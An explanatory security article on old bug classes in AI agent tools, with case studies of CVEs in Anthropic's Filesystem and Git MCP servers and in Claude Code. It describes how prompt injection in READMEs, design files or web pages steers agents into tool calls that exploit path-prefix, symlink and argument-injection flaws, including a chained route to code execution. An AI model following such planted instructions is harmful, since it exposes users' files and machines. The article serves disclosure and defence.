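# Old Security Bugs in the File, Command and Network Tools of AI Agents

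## How agents act on a computer, and the bugs their tools inherit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by acting on a computer. It reads files, runs commands and fetches web pages, and uses the results to choose its next step. The model can only produce text, so ordinary software, called the tool layer, carries out the actions specified in that text. Programmers write this layer in the same languages and with the same libraries as other software, and it has the same kinds of bugs.

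Many of these bugs are old. In *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, an article for the security company Endor Labs, Kennedy (2026) reviews a year of disclosed flaws in agent tools. They include path traversal, where a tool reads files outside the directory it should stay in; command injection, where it runs commands nobody intended; and server-side request forgery, where it contacts machines it should not. Developers of operating systems and web software had already named all three and worked out remedies.

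### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to summarise a to-do list in a project. The program that runs the agent has already given the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the file-reading tool and gives the path of the to-do list. The tool's code joins that path to the workspace, the directory the agent should work in, and checks that the resulting path is inside it. The tool then has the kernel, the core of the operating system, open the file. The kernel finds the file, and the tool reads it and returns the contents to the model as more text.

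Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *AI Security*, a blog post by the security company Tenable, shows the messages. The agent's side sends "tools/list" to an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and the server replies with their names, descriptions and argument types. To use a tool, the agent's side sends "tools/call" with the tool's name and arguments. Tenable's sample tool is a function that takes one argument, a web address of type "string", and fetches whatever is at that address. The type doesn't restrict which address the string can hold, so any limit has to come from a check inside the function, and the sample has no such check.

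The tool layer handles commands and web addresses much as it handles paths. It might compare the text of a command with an allowlist of permitted commands, or search it for forbidden characters, before passing it to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. For a web address, it extracts the host name and compares it with a list. A network library then uses a name resolver to turn the name into a numeric address, and may follow a redirect to a different host.

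### The check and the use

In each of these cases, one piece of software checks a string and another interprets it. The check works only if the developer correctly predicted how the kernel, shell or resolver would interpret the string. If the prediction is wrong, the system acts on a different file, command or address from the one that passed the check.

A flaw in Smarty, a template engine for PHP websites, shows the same problem in software that doesn't involve AI. Smarty lets an administrator restrict templates to trusted directories. According to the August 2026 advisory reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-61*, a page in a public vulnerability database, Smarty's check normalized the requested path as text without checking whether any part of it was a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another path. The function that then read the file did follow links, so a link inside a trusted directory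 could pass the check and lead to a file outside that directory. The repaired version gets the file's canonical path, which is its real location after all links and relative parts are resolved, and compares that with the trusted directories. It still falls back on the text of the path when the file does not exist yet.

Even a correct check on a path name can be out of date by the time a program acts on it. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, attribute this to how Unix names files. The kernel looks up each directory in a path name in turn, and repeats the lookup every time a program uses the name, so two operations on the same name can reach different files. A file descriptor, the reference that a program receives when it opens a file, stays attached to the file itself, so every operation on it reaches the same file.

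### The bugs and their remedies

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each kind of software weakness a number and a definition.

Path traversal means using a crafted path to reach a file outside the permitted directory. For example, a tool that may read only the recipes folder is given a path that steps up one level, and it returns a shopping list stored outside that folder. MITRE's *CWE-22*, which dates from July 2006, cites a chapter on the subject in a 2002 Microsoft Press book. The standard remedy is to work out the canonical path before checking it. Where the set of files is small, a program can accept only fixed identifiers instead of paths, with each identifier standing for one file.

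MITRE's examples also show how developers get the check wrong. One program accepts any path that begins with the name of the safe directory, although later parts of the path can lead back out. (Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server had a similar text check.) Another program uses a standard Python function to join the working directory to the requested path. If the requested path is absolute, meaning it starts from the top of the file system, the function discards the working directory without raising an error.

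Link following means acting on a link's target without checking where the target is. If an entry called "notes" in a project is a link to the user's diary, a tool that adds a line to the notes adds it to the diary. MITRE's *CWE-59*, also from 2006, lists early cases in a text editor, a window manager and an antivirus updater. In most of the cases, one user of a shared Unix machine could trick a program into overwriting another user's files. The coding standards it refers to recommend using canonical paths, checking for links, and avoiding files that untrusted users can modify.

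A program that checks for one kind of link can miss another. The Python library for ONNX, a file format for machine-learning models, checked for symbolic links before reading a model's external data. It did not check for hard links, which are second names for the same file and look like ordinary files. The GCVE record lists version 1.21.0, from 2026, as the fix. MITRE's list includes an older case of a program that checked for symbolic links but could be attacked through a hard link.

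A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw (TOCTOU) arises when the thing checked can change before the program uses it. A tool confirms that a draft is an ordinary file, another program swaps it for a link to the calendar, and the tool's next sentence lands in the calendar. The idea goes back to studies of operating-system security in the 1970s. Bishop and Dilger split it into two conditions, both of which an attacker needs. There must be an interval between two operations on the same name, and somebody untrusted must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval. Their rule for the second condition is compact:

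w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the directories on the way to the file f, and w is true if an untrusted user can change what a name refers to during the interval I. The sign ∨ means "or", so if w is true for even one directory, the whole path is unsafe. A coding agent's workspace may do badly on this test, since it often holds packages and build scripts that strangers wrote, and those scripts can change files while they run.

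Bishop and Dilger's analysis implies that a program should open the file once and do everything else, including checks, through the descriptor. MITRE's *CWE-367* advises against checking before use at all, because the check gives a false sense of security, but acknowledges that this doesn't fix the underlying problem. It also notes that not every link bug is a TOCTOU bug. In Smarty, the link could be in place a year beforehand, so an attacker didn't have to win a race.

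Agents add a slower version of the same gap, because something an agent reads in one tool call can change before the agent acts on it in a later call. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) took 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, an existing agent benchmark, and labelled 56 of them by hand as open to such a change, which is a count of opportunities rather than successful attacks. In the benchmark's Slack tasks, the gap averaged 1.7 seconds, which is long by the standards of file races, and merging the two calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds.

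Their other result is harder to interpret. Three defences together reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, but without any defence the planner had produced vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks. The automatic monitor caught 14% of the vulnerable plans. Since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66, the original 12% may reflect only the vulnerable runs the monitor caught.

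In command injection, data that a program passes to a shell makes the shell run an unintended command. For example, a tool might insert a file name into a command that counts the file's words. If the name contains a command separator followed by `date`, the shell also prints today's date. MITRE's *CWE-78* treats letting someone else choose the whole command as a different programming mistake. A coding agent's command tool allows this on purpose, which makes it hard to filter.

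The main remedy for a fixed command is to run it without a shell. Most languages have a function that starts a program directly and takes each argument as a separate item, so separator characters have no special meaning. Both the bug and the remedy were well known by the time agents arrived. In 2010 the OWASP Top Ten, a widely used ranking of web application risks, put injection first.

Passing arguments separately does not prevent argument injection, in which the called program reads a piece of data as an option instead of a value. For example, when a tool lists a file whose name starts with a hyphen, the listing program can treat the name as an option and sort its output differently. MITRE's *CWE-88* describes a check that allows only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, which blocks path traversal and command injection but still allows a hyphen at the start. Many programs accept a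 marker that means "no more options after this", and developers can also require values to start with a letter or number.

This bug kept recurring long before agents existed. In the case that MITRE calls canonical, one program passed a user's text to another, which read the opening characters as an option and ran as the Unix administrator. The telnet service in Solaris 10 and 11 later had nearly the same flaw. PHPMailer, a mail library, was vulnerable in 2016 even though it checked that the sender's address was well formed. Well-formed addresses may contain spaces, and the mail program read the text after a space as further options.

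Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a program send network requests to unintended addresses. For example, someone could give a page-summarising service the address of the office printer and get back a summary of the toner levels. SSRF is the youngest of these bugs. The references in MITRE's *CWE-918* start with a February 2008 talk on web portals by Deral Heiland, and MITRE added the entry in 2013. OWASP gave SSRF its own category in 2021.

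The preferred remedy is an allowlist of the addresses a program may contact. If the program has to reach arbitrary addresses, MITRE suggests a blocklist of private ones, but rates it only moderately effective and warns that attackers can often get around it. MITRE's examples include a redirect to a local address and a numeric address written in a number base that the check does not handle. An agent's general web-fetching tool has to reach arbitrary addresses, because its purpose is to open pages that nobody listed in advance.

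### Whose request is it?

Most of these definitions assume an attacker and a program with something to protect, and a local file tool used to have neither. If its user typed a path outside the project, the tool opened a file that the user was already entitled to open. MITRE even advises people who scan code for path traversal to set aside cases that only an administrator or other privileged user could exploit, because these may be valid behaviour.

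In an agent, a model calls the tools directly, and it may be acting on text that a stranger wrote. In prompt injection, the model treats text in a file, web page or message as an instruction. Kennedy describes the usual route, which does not require the attacker to have access to the user's machine. An attacker puts the text in a project's README file, a bug report or a web page, the agent reads it during ordinary work, and the model calls a tool with arguments the attacker chose.

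Kennedy's example is the Framelink server, which connects coding assistants to the design program Figma and had more than 600,000 downloads. The server built a shell command out of text it received, a plain case of command injection. An instruction hidden in a design file or a comment could reach the shell through the assistant. The standard fix is to start the download program directly with separate arguments, and it needs no change for AI.

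Attackers use prompt injection to reach a bug in a tool, but the injection and the bug are separate problems. Kennedy argues that models cannot reliably distinguish an operator's instructions from instructions in the content they process, and concludes that tools should treat a model's output as untrusted input. Tenable finds that developers tend to assume instead that the model will use a tool only in the expected way. It also points out that a server reachable over a network can receive tool calls with no model involved.

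Security people have called a tool in this position a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the computer-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

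Hardy then considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were also sensitive, and there would be more. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted on authority from two parties and had no way to specify whose it was using for which file. Hardy favoured using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so the compiler would have no file name to check.

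Hardy remarks that the code for the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission. A file tool that trusts its caller can go wrong in the same way, without any change to its code, once the caller is a model that reads strangers' text. The tool cannot easily check where a request originated. The tool calls in Tenable's examples contain a tool's name and its arguments, but do not indicate whether the idea came from the user or from a web page. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* defines this weakness as a failure to preserve the original source of a request before passing it on, and MITRE's catalogue lists SSRF under it.

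### Reading a CVE entry

A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists individual flaws. The Smarty flaw is CVE-2026-62992. The year is part of the number, and the digits after it only identify the entry. The GCVE record adds CWE labels for the kind of bug, here CWE-22 and CWE-61, a narrower entry for Unix symbolic links. Labelling varies, so similar bugs can have different CWE numbers. The most useful line for anyone running the software gives the affected versions and the first repaired ones, which are 5.8.2 and, in the older series, 4.5.7.

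Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The score is calculated from a string of abbreviations that is often more informative than the number. The string for the Smarty bug means that an attack can come over the network and is not complicated, but requires high privileges, and that a successful attack exposes confidential data without altering anything. The bug's overall rating is "moderate".

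These abbreviations are easy to misread when applied to agents. The ONNX flaw has a "local" attack vector and requires the user to take part, but the attacker can be remote. The advisory describes a malicious model that a stranger publishes online and the victim downloads and opens. A poisoned README file reaches an agent in much the same way.

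## Anthropic's file server: a path check that compared text

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server gives a model tools for working with files on the user's computer. In March 2025 Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found two ways around the restriction that should have kept those tools inside certain directories. Both flaws were in one function of about forty lines. One flaw allowed a request even after the function had correctly determined that the file was off limits.

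### What "allowed directories" promised

The server is a small program for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the project's README, lists tools to read, write and edit files, create and list directories, move files, and search. The user names one or more "allowed directories" when starting the server. In newer versions, the program that runs the agent can also supply them. The maintainers promise in the README that the server will "only allow operations within directories specified" in one of these ways. Most of the tool descriptions given to the model, which are in the server's code that Glama also hosts, end with "Only works within allowed directories."

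The server relied on a function called `validatePath` to keep requests inside the allowed directories. The function took the path from a tool call and either returned a path for the tool to use or raised an error. The operating system did not enforce this limit, because the server normally runs with its user's permissions and the kernel will open any file for it that the user could open.

How much anyone should have relied on it is debatable. In the README of their repository, the Model Context Protocol maintainers call their servers educational examples and "not as production-ready solutions". The same page describes the file server as "Secure file operations with configurable access controls". Plenty of people install it. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, a post to a security mailing list, put its downloads at about 2.8 million a month. (Eve is a self-described automated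 security researcher.)

### A sibling directory with a longer name

Suppose Ana started the server with one allowed directory, `/home/ana/recipes`. When a tool call arrived, `validatePath` first made the requested path absolute and normalized it. Normalizing removes any steps up to a parent directory (`..`), so the oldest form of path traversal failed. The function then checked whether the path began with the same text as the allowed directory.

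Ana also has a directory called `/home/ana/recipes-private`. It sits beside the allowed directory, but its name begins with the same characters, so the text comparison wrongly accepts it, a bug recorded as CVE-2025-53110.

| Requested path | Begins with the allowed text? | Inside the allowed directory? |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/recipes/soup.txt` | yes | yes |
| `/home/ana/recipes-private/soup.txt` | yes | no |
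| `/home/ana/letters/soup.txt` | no | no |

To get the right answer, a program can split both paths at the separators and compare whole components. Write the allowed directory as a₁, a₂, …, aₘ and the requested path as r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The requested path is inside exactly when

n ≥ m, and rᵢ = aᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

For Ana, a₃ is "recipes" and r₃ is "recipes-private". They differ, so the program refuses. The text comparison checked every component correctly except the last, where it required only that rₘ begin with aₘ.

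The flaw exposed only directories that sat beside the allowed one and had names beginning with its name, along with everything in them. Ana's letters stayed out of reach. Beber describes the same limit in *EscapeRoute*. People often give directories such names. Someone who copies a project before a risky change may well add "-backup" or "-old" to the copy's name, and someone who wants to keep a few files away from an agent may move them to a directory named like Ana's.

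Most developers fix this error by keeping the text comparison and adding a separator. The program accepts a path if it equals the allowed directory or begins with that directory followed by a slash. "recipes-private" does not begin with "recipes/", so the check rejects the sibling directory. A third-party project's version of the function, hosted on Glama, includes the special cases that this approach requires. For example, the top directory of a Unix system is already a slash, and adding another would make it match nothing.

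Windows network paths, which start with two backslashes, caused similar trouble in the official server. Christian-Sidak, a contributor, proposed a fix and added tests for them. According to a related commit from April 2026, normalization can leave a separator at the end of such a path, so adding another produces two. The server then refuses files that it should allow, which is annoying for Windows users but doesn't expose anything.

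The error was well known by the time Anthropic's developers made it. MITRE's examples include a similar error. The programmer of Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, which is written in Go, left the comment "/tmp/foo should not match /tmp/foobar" next to the separator code. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, made the same mistake with domain names in a check on web addresses.

### A refusal that the code caught and discarded

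Comparing paths component by component would not have helped with CVE-2025-53109, which involves symbolic links. If `/home/ana/recipes/menu` is a link to a letter in `/home/ana/letters`, the link's path is still inside the allowed directory, so any comparison of names will accept it.

Anthropic's developers had anticipated this, so after the text comparison, `validatePath` got the canonical path from the file system. That path was in the letters directory, so the function raised the error "Access denied - symlink target outside allowed directories". If the error had reached the tool, the request would have ended there.

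The error never got that far, because the programmer had put this code in a `try` block. In JavaScript, if anything in a `try` block raises an error, the program jumps to the `catch` block that follows and carries on from there. The programmer needed a `catch` block here because a file that an agent wants to create doesn't exist yet, so a request for its canonical path fails. To handle that case, the `catch` block looked up the canonical path of the parent directory instead. If the parent was inside an allowed directory, the function returned the path and the tool could create the file.

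But the `catch` block caught every error from the `try` block, including the one the function itself threw to refuse the path, without checking which error it was. For Ana's menu, it looked up the link's parent, the recipes directory. That directory is allowed, so the function returned the link's path. The tool then opened that path, the kernel followed the link, and the tool returned the letter.

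Checking the parent directory makes sense for a new file, because the file will go there. For a link, the parent directory only shows where the link is. The programmer needed the link's target, which the function had already resolved and then discarded.

A path check can find that a path is inside the allowed directory, find that it is outside, or fail to determine which. The program should open the file only in the first case. If it responds to either of the other results by trying a weaker test, an attacker only has to pass the weaker test. Security engineers use the term "failing closed" for the safer design, in which the program refuses whenever a check fails for any reason. Wrongly refusing a file does much less harm than wrongly accepting one, because the user sees an error message and can act on it, while after a wrong acceptance everything appears to work and nobody has a reason to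 investigate.

The same function contains a second, harmless copy of the mistake. The check on the parent directory had its own `try` block, and the next `catch` block also discarded the check's "access denied" error. But that `catch` block always raised another error, "Parent directory does not exist", so the request still failed. The message was wrong, since the parent could exist but be off limits.

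The narrow fix is to run the fallback only for the error it was written to handle. The Go file server does this. In the code that Glama reproduces, the function falls back to the parent directory only if the error is "does not exist", and returns any other error to the caller as a refusal. The code editor Cursor later had a bug in a similar fallback, so the mistake seems easy to make.

### What an attacker needed, and what the repair had to cover

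The link flaw exposed much more than the prefix flaw, because through a link the server would read or write any file that its user could. Beber also used it to make macOS open the Calculator at the next login, by having the server write a file to a folder that macOS checks for programs to start. A flaw that lets an attacker write files often lets them run commands too, because so many files on a computer determine what it runs.

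However, someone first had to put a link in place, and the server has no tool for creating links. The link had to come from elsewhere, such as another account on the machine, another tool that runs commands, or a downloaded project. In Beber's demonstration, a user with few privileges created the link, and Claude was running for a user with more. This setup closely resembles the shared Unix machines in MITRE's early cases.

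Beber combined the two flaws by putting the link in a sibling directory, but pointed out that an attacker who could write to the allowed directory could put the link there instead. Fixing only the text comparison would therefore have left the link flaw open.

The path of an allowed directory can also contain links. On a Mac, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a user allows a directory under `/tmp`, the canonical path of every file in it starts with `/private`, so a correct comparison against the directory's original path would reject them all. The repaired server finds the canonical path of each allowed directory at startup, so that both paths in the comparison are canonical.

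A good check also has to run on every path. Eve found that iceener's third-party file server correctly refused to read a file through a linked directory but returned the same file's contents in a search. The search function checked its starting directory and then searched everything below it, including links, without checking again. Eve reported this to the maintainer on 9 September 2026 and had received no reply when the post was published. The fix is to find each entry's canonical path during the search and compare it again.

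According to Eve, Anthropic's server and two other file servers now do this, and Eve concluded that the problem "is not systemic". That is a reasonable reading of a handful of projects, but it is not a broad survey. Like any design of this kind, the server still leaves a gap between checking a path and opening it by name, which is the interval that Bishop and Dilger described. Opening files relative to a directory handle is one way to avoid it.

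### Three months to a patch, and two scores

Beber found both flaws on 30 March 2025 and reported them to Anthropic the same day. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released the patch on 1 July, 93 days after the report. Beber thanked the company for "fast, professional handling". Three months seems slow for a change to a few lines of code in a program that people were already using, although the dates don't show how much of that time went into the repair.

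Users should have version 2025.7.1 or later. The records are less clear about the older version numbers. *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (dsp-ant, 2025), the maintainers' advisory for the prefix flaw, lists 0.6.3 as a patched version but then tells users to install 0.6.4. *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (NVD, 2025), the entry for the link flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, also gives 0.6.4.

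The severity scores for the link flaw also differ. Beber gave it 8.4 in a post of 2 July 2025, which Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, reproduces. The official score is 7.3. The same post gives the prefix flaw 7.3, as does INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Beber's ranking is easier to defend than the official scores, which come from identical strings of abbreviations and so cannot distinguish access to a few sibling directories from access to every file the user owns. Oddly, the string records no loss of confidentiality or integrity in the "vulnerable system" but a high loss of both in "subsequent" systems. Presumably the scorers treated the server as one system and the user's files as another. Someone who read only the first half of the string would conclude that the flaw exposed no data.

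During the tests, Claude accessed a directory that was not on the server's list, then called the tool that returns the allowed directories and commented that the mismatch might be a "security vulnerability". Beber includes this single anecdote as a bonus observation, and describes the model as having been prompted to reflect on its permissions. Such remarks could help people find bugs, but this one came after the server had already returned the directory's contents.

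### The same comparison in Claude Code

Beber next looked at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, thinking the same company, and possibly the same developers, might have repeated the mistake. Claude Code can read files in the directory where the user starts it, and is supposed to ask permission before accessing files outside it. It isn't open source, so Beber used an automated tool to make its compressed JavaScript readable and asked Claude to explain the result.

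Claude Code's path check was one line long. According to Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which includes Beber's account, the check converted the requested path and the working directory to absolute paths and tested whether the first began with the second. This was the same prefix error as in the file server, and it received the identifier CVE-2025-54794. If Ana had started Claude Code in her recipes directory, it could have read `recipes-private` without asking her. Beber also found the link flaw in Claude Code, but the product's security model did not cover it.

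GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) lists two conditions for an attack. A directory whose name starts with the working directory's name must exist, or the attacker must be able to create one. The attacker must also get untrusted content into the model's context window (the text that the model works from), which is the usual route for prompt injection.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) lists official severity scores of 7.7 (high) under CVSS version 4.0 and 9.1 (critical) under version 3. The vector string for the 9.1 score describes a simple attack that needs no action by the user. This is hard to reconcile with the advisory, according to which the attack depends on the presence of a suitably named directory.

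Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111. According to the advisory, the cause was "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison", so the new check presumably compares canonical paths. Anthropic could distribute the fix more easily than most developers of agent tools could, because Claude Code normally updates itself. By the time the advisory came out in August 2025, the company had forced everyone off versions older than 1.0.24.

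The advisory's wording is a little misleading for developers fixing the same bug elsewhere, because finding the canonical path doesn't fix the prefix error by itself. The canonical path of `/home/ana/recipes-private` is the same path, and its text still begins with the name of the allowed directory. A developer has to find the canonical path to resolve links, then compare whole path components to exclude sibling directories like this one.

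The names of the library functions make this easier to get wrong. The Claude Code check called the Node.js function `path.resolve`, which only tidies the text of a path and never reads the disk, although its name suggests that it finds where the path leads. The function that follows links is `fs.realpath`, which the file server did use.

Developers building servers in Python no longer have to write this check themselves. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents `safe_join`, a function in the official Python kit that combines a base directory with a requested path and raises an error if the resolved result is outside the base.

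## Anthropic's Git server: a limit that was set but never checked

Anthropic publishes a Git server in the same collection as the file server, with a setting that should confine a model to one location. The Git server never checked requests against this setting, whereas the file server compared every request with its allowed directories but sometimes got the answer wrong. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes this flaw and two others, all of which the security company reported to Anthropic in 2025. A fourth flaw turned up after Anthropic had fixed those three.

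Most developers use Git to keep a history of their files. A directory with such a history is called a repository. To add to the history, a developer stages files, which tells Git what to record next, and then makes a commit, which records it. A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions. Anthropic's server, `mcp-server-git`, gives a model about a dozen Git operations as tools. ecosyste.ms' *mcp-server-git*, a package listing from autumn 2025, shows 48,792 downloads in a month, far below the 2.8 million that Eve later gave for the file server.

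### The setting and the request

A user can start the server with the `--repository` option and a path. Suppose Ana keeps her recipes in one repository and her diary in another, and starts the server with the recipes. Every tool call also has a `repo_path` argument, which names the repository to work on. If a call named the diary, the server opened it. Cyata found that the code took the path from the request and never compared it with the `--repository` path. The bug is CVE-2025-68145.

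The setting's one effect was that the server checked at startup that the path led to a Git repository. Ana would have got an error if she had mistyped the path, so she had good reason to think the setting worked. She wouldn't have discovered otherwise through ordinary use, because a model working on recipes names the recipes repository in its calls, and those calls succeed with or without a limit.

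A reviewer can find a faulty check by reading it and testing it with unusual paths. When the check is missing, there is no faulty line to find, so the reviewer has to start from what the setting is supposed to restrict and search for the code that enforces it, or write a test that requests a different repository and passes only if the server refuses.

One user did notice, and complained in the title of a public issue on the project's GitHub page that the parameter "is ignored" and that the server "gives full disk access". A contributor, sparesparrow, proposed a fix in *Resolve #604 Running mcp-server-git with uvx gives full disk access*. A maintainer labelled the proposal "enhancement" on 27 March 2025, three days before Beber found the flaws in the file server and three months before Cyata's report. The same maintainer changed the label to "bug" in July.

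The best idea in the proposal was to ignore `repo_path` when the user had configured only one repository and always use that repository, so the server would have no requested path to check. But sparesparrow also added a list of forbidden system directories, a mode for several repositories, and tool descriptions that changed with the mode. A smaller change might have been merged sooner, but the proposal grew to 25 commits, and in late July the maintainers were still looking for reviewers.

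Anthropic eventually fixed the bug by keeping the argument and checking it. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server now resolves the configured and requested repositories to their canonical paths and confirms that the requested path is inside the configured one before it runs any Git operation.

The fix helps only people who use the setting. The project's current README, *mcp-server-git*, warns that without it the server "reads and writes any Git repository the server process can reach". The README's sample configuration for Claude Desktop includes the setting, but the sample for the editor VS Code does not. Users who never set a limit had none to bypass and still have none after updating, so Cyata's claim that the flaws worked "on any configuration out of the box" needs qualifying.

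### A tool that created repositories anywhere

The server did have one accidental restriction, because nearly all its tools need an existing Git repository. Those tools could do nothing with an ordinary directory, such as a folder of letters.

The exception was `git_init`, which created a new repository in whatever directory the request named. The other tools would then work there, so a model could stage Ana's letters and read them in a diff. This flaw is CVE-2025-68143.

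Anthropic fixed the flaw by removing the tool that created repositories. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) explains that the server is meant to work only on existing repositories. Anthropic could have added a check instead, but it would have had to run before the tool created anything. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a sensitive directory has become a repository, later calls can name it and stay entirely within it. Checking that each call stays inside its own repository would therefore not catch the problem. The check has to compare the requested path with the location the user chose at the start. In this server that location is already a repository, so a creation tool confined to it would have been of little use.

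The code change, *Merge pull request #2757 from 0dd/security/git-server-optimization*, added 6 lines and removed 29. Its description is "Git Server Path Restriction", but the code just below the deleted lines still opened whatever repository the request named.

### A revision that Git read as an option

The diff tool compares the current files with a branch or commit that the model names. The server passed this name to Git as a separate argument, which prevents command injection but not argument injection, because Git treated a name that began with a dash as an option. Argument injection also bypassed the command filters of other agents.

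One of Git's diff options writes the diff to a file, so a tool for viewing changes could overwrite any file the user could write to. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes the effect as overwriting, while Cyata calls it deletion. Both descriptions are fair, since the diff is usually empty and leaves an empty file. The checkout tool, which switches to another branch, passed its argument to Git in the same way.

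The repaired tools apply two checks before they call Git. They refuse any value that begins with a dash, and they look the value up in the repository to confirm that it names a real revision. Here is how the checks treat four values, with a harmless option (`--stat`, which asks for a summary) standing in for a dangerous one:

| Value | Begins with a dash? | Names a revision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
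| `main`, an existing branch | no | yes | accepted |
| `soup`, where no such branch exists | no | no | refused |
| `--stat` | yes | no | refused |
| `--stat`, where someone has planted a branch of that name | yes | yes | refused |

The last row shows why the developers kept both checks. The lookup alone would reject nearly every option, because an option isn't normally the name of a revision. But a comment in the repaired code, which Glama's *git_diff* reproduces, warns that a revision with an option's name might exist if somebody had tampered with the repository's files. The lookup would then succeed, and Git would still read the name as an option. The dash rule is needed to prevent this because the repaired call doesn't use an end-of-options marker.

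The dash rule is a blocklist with a single entry. Blocklists have a poor record, but this one covers a short and fixed piece of syntax. The lookup is closer to an allowlist whose permitted values come from the repository. Glama also shows that the tool now has a "read-only" label, which indicates to the agent's side that the tool changes nothing, something the old code could not guarantee.

### What two servers can do together

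Cyata's most serious finding was a way to run code on the user's machine. The attack needed a second tool that could write files, either Anthropic's file server or a code editor's built-in tool. Neither the Git server nor the file server has a tool for running programs.

This worked because a repository contains configuration as well as history, and the configuration can name programs for Git to run during routine operations. The file server handles a configuration file like any other text, but Git follows the instructions in it. Someone reviewing the file server alone would see a program that writes text in permitted places, and someone reviewing the Git server alone would see one that manages versions, so neither reviewer would notice a way to run programs.

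A harmless example has the same structure. Suppose one tool can edit Ana's notes, and another prints every document listed in her note called "to print". Neither tool alone lets a model choose a document and print it, but a model with both can add any document to the note and then print it.

Huang and colleagues have a notation that makes the point precise. They write E for the set of file system effects that a call can have, given a fixed starting state of the disk. If call a comes before call b, then in general

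E(a, then b) ≠ E(a) ∪ E(b),

because a has changed the state in which b runs. Permission systems that approve tools one at a time work from the right-hand side. The researchers acknowledge that two tools can each respect their own boundary and still break it as a pair. Their tests covered particular sequences and did not search for such pairs systematically, so they give no estimate of how common the problem is.

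Cyata's phrase "out of the box" fits this finding less well than the others, because the Git server alone was not enough. Cyata says most setups had some way to write files, which is plausible for coding editors. However, it gives no count and notes that some of these ways have since become more restricted.

Removing `git_init` made the combination harder to reach but did not eliminate it, because existing repositories have configuration too. Trovato (2026), in *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145…*, advises people who run both servers to check whether the file server can write to repository directories and reach the configuration there. They can't tell this from having updated either server, because it depends on which directories they have allowed.

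### From "informative" to three CVEs

Cyata sent its first report on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a service that handles security reports for companies. The report covered the ignored setting and the tool that created repositories. The next day, the report was marked "informative", a status for reports that contain useful information but don't require a fix.

The researchers then looked for attacks that would do more direct harm. On 6 July they sent a second report, which covered the argument injection and the code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The three CVEs and a fix followed on 17 December, 176 days after the first report, compared with 93 days for the file server's fix.

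Two of those CVEs describe flaws from the report that Anthropic initially marked "informative". Cyata doesn't give Anthropic's reasons. Perhaps the reviewer did not think of the setting as a security boundary, since the documentation barely described it. Even the README on the package page for Anthropic's *mcp-server-git 2026.1.14* (2026) uses `--repository` in its sample configurations without explaining what it limits. Poor documentation would be a weak excuse, though, because in a public issue that was already open, a user had taken the setting for a limit and found that it did nothing.

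The decision looks worse because a week later, on 1 July, Anthropic released the fix that made the file server enforce its own limits. The Git server's release with the same version number, 2025.7.1, still ignored its setting.

Anthropic removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, about twelve weeks before it published the advisory. During those weeks, anyone who looked at the release could see that the tool was gone, but no advisory explained why updating mattered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* dates the fixes to December, although this one came earlier.

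Version 2025.12.18 fixes all three flaws. (OSV lists 2025.12.17 in its description of the ignored setting, but 2025.12.18 elsewhere in the same record.) Claude Code normally updates itself, but users install the Git server in several ways, some of which could leave them with an old version. On 23 January 2026 Trovato found that the official image for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, still contained version 0.6.2, released before any of the fixes. The launcher that the README recommends could also keep running an old copy from its cache.

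### The paths that the December check missed

The December check covered `repo_path`, but the staging tool, `git_add`, also takes a list of file paths. A request could name Ana's recipes repository, pass the check, and then list a path that led out of the repository to one of her letters.

Write R for the configured repository, r for the one named in the request, and f₁, …, fₙ for the real locations of the listed files. To keep the server within its limit, the code has to confirm that

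r is inside R, and fᵢ is inside r for every i from 1 to n.

The December version confirmed only that r was inside R. NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail* (2026) records the omission as a new path traversal flaw.

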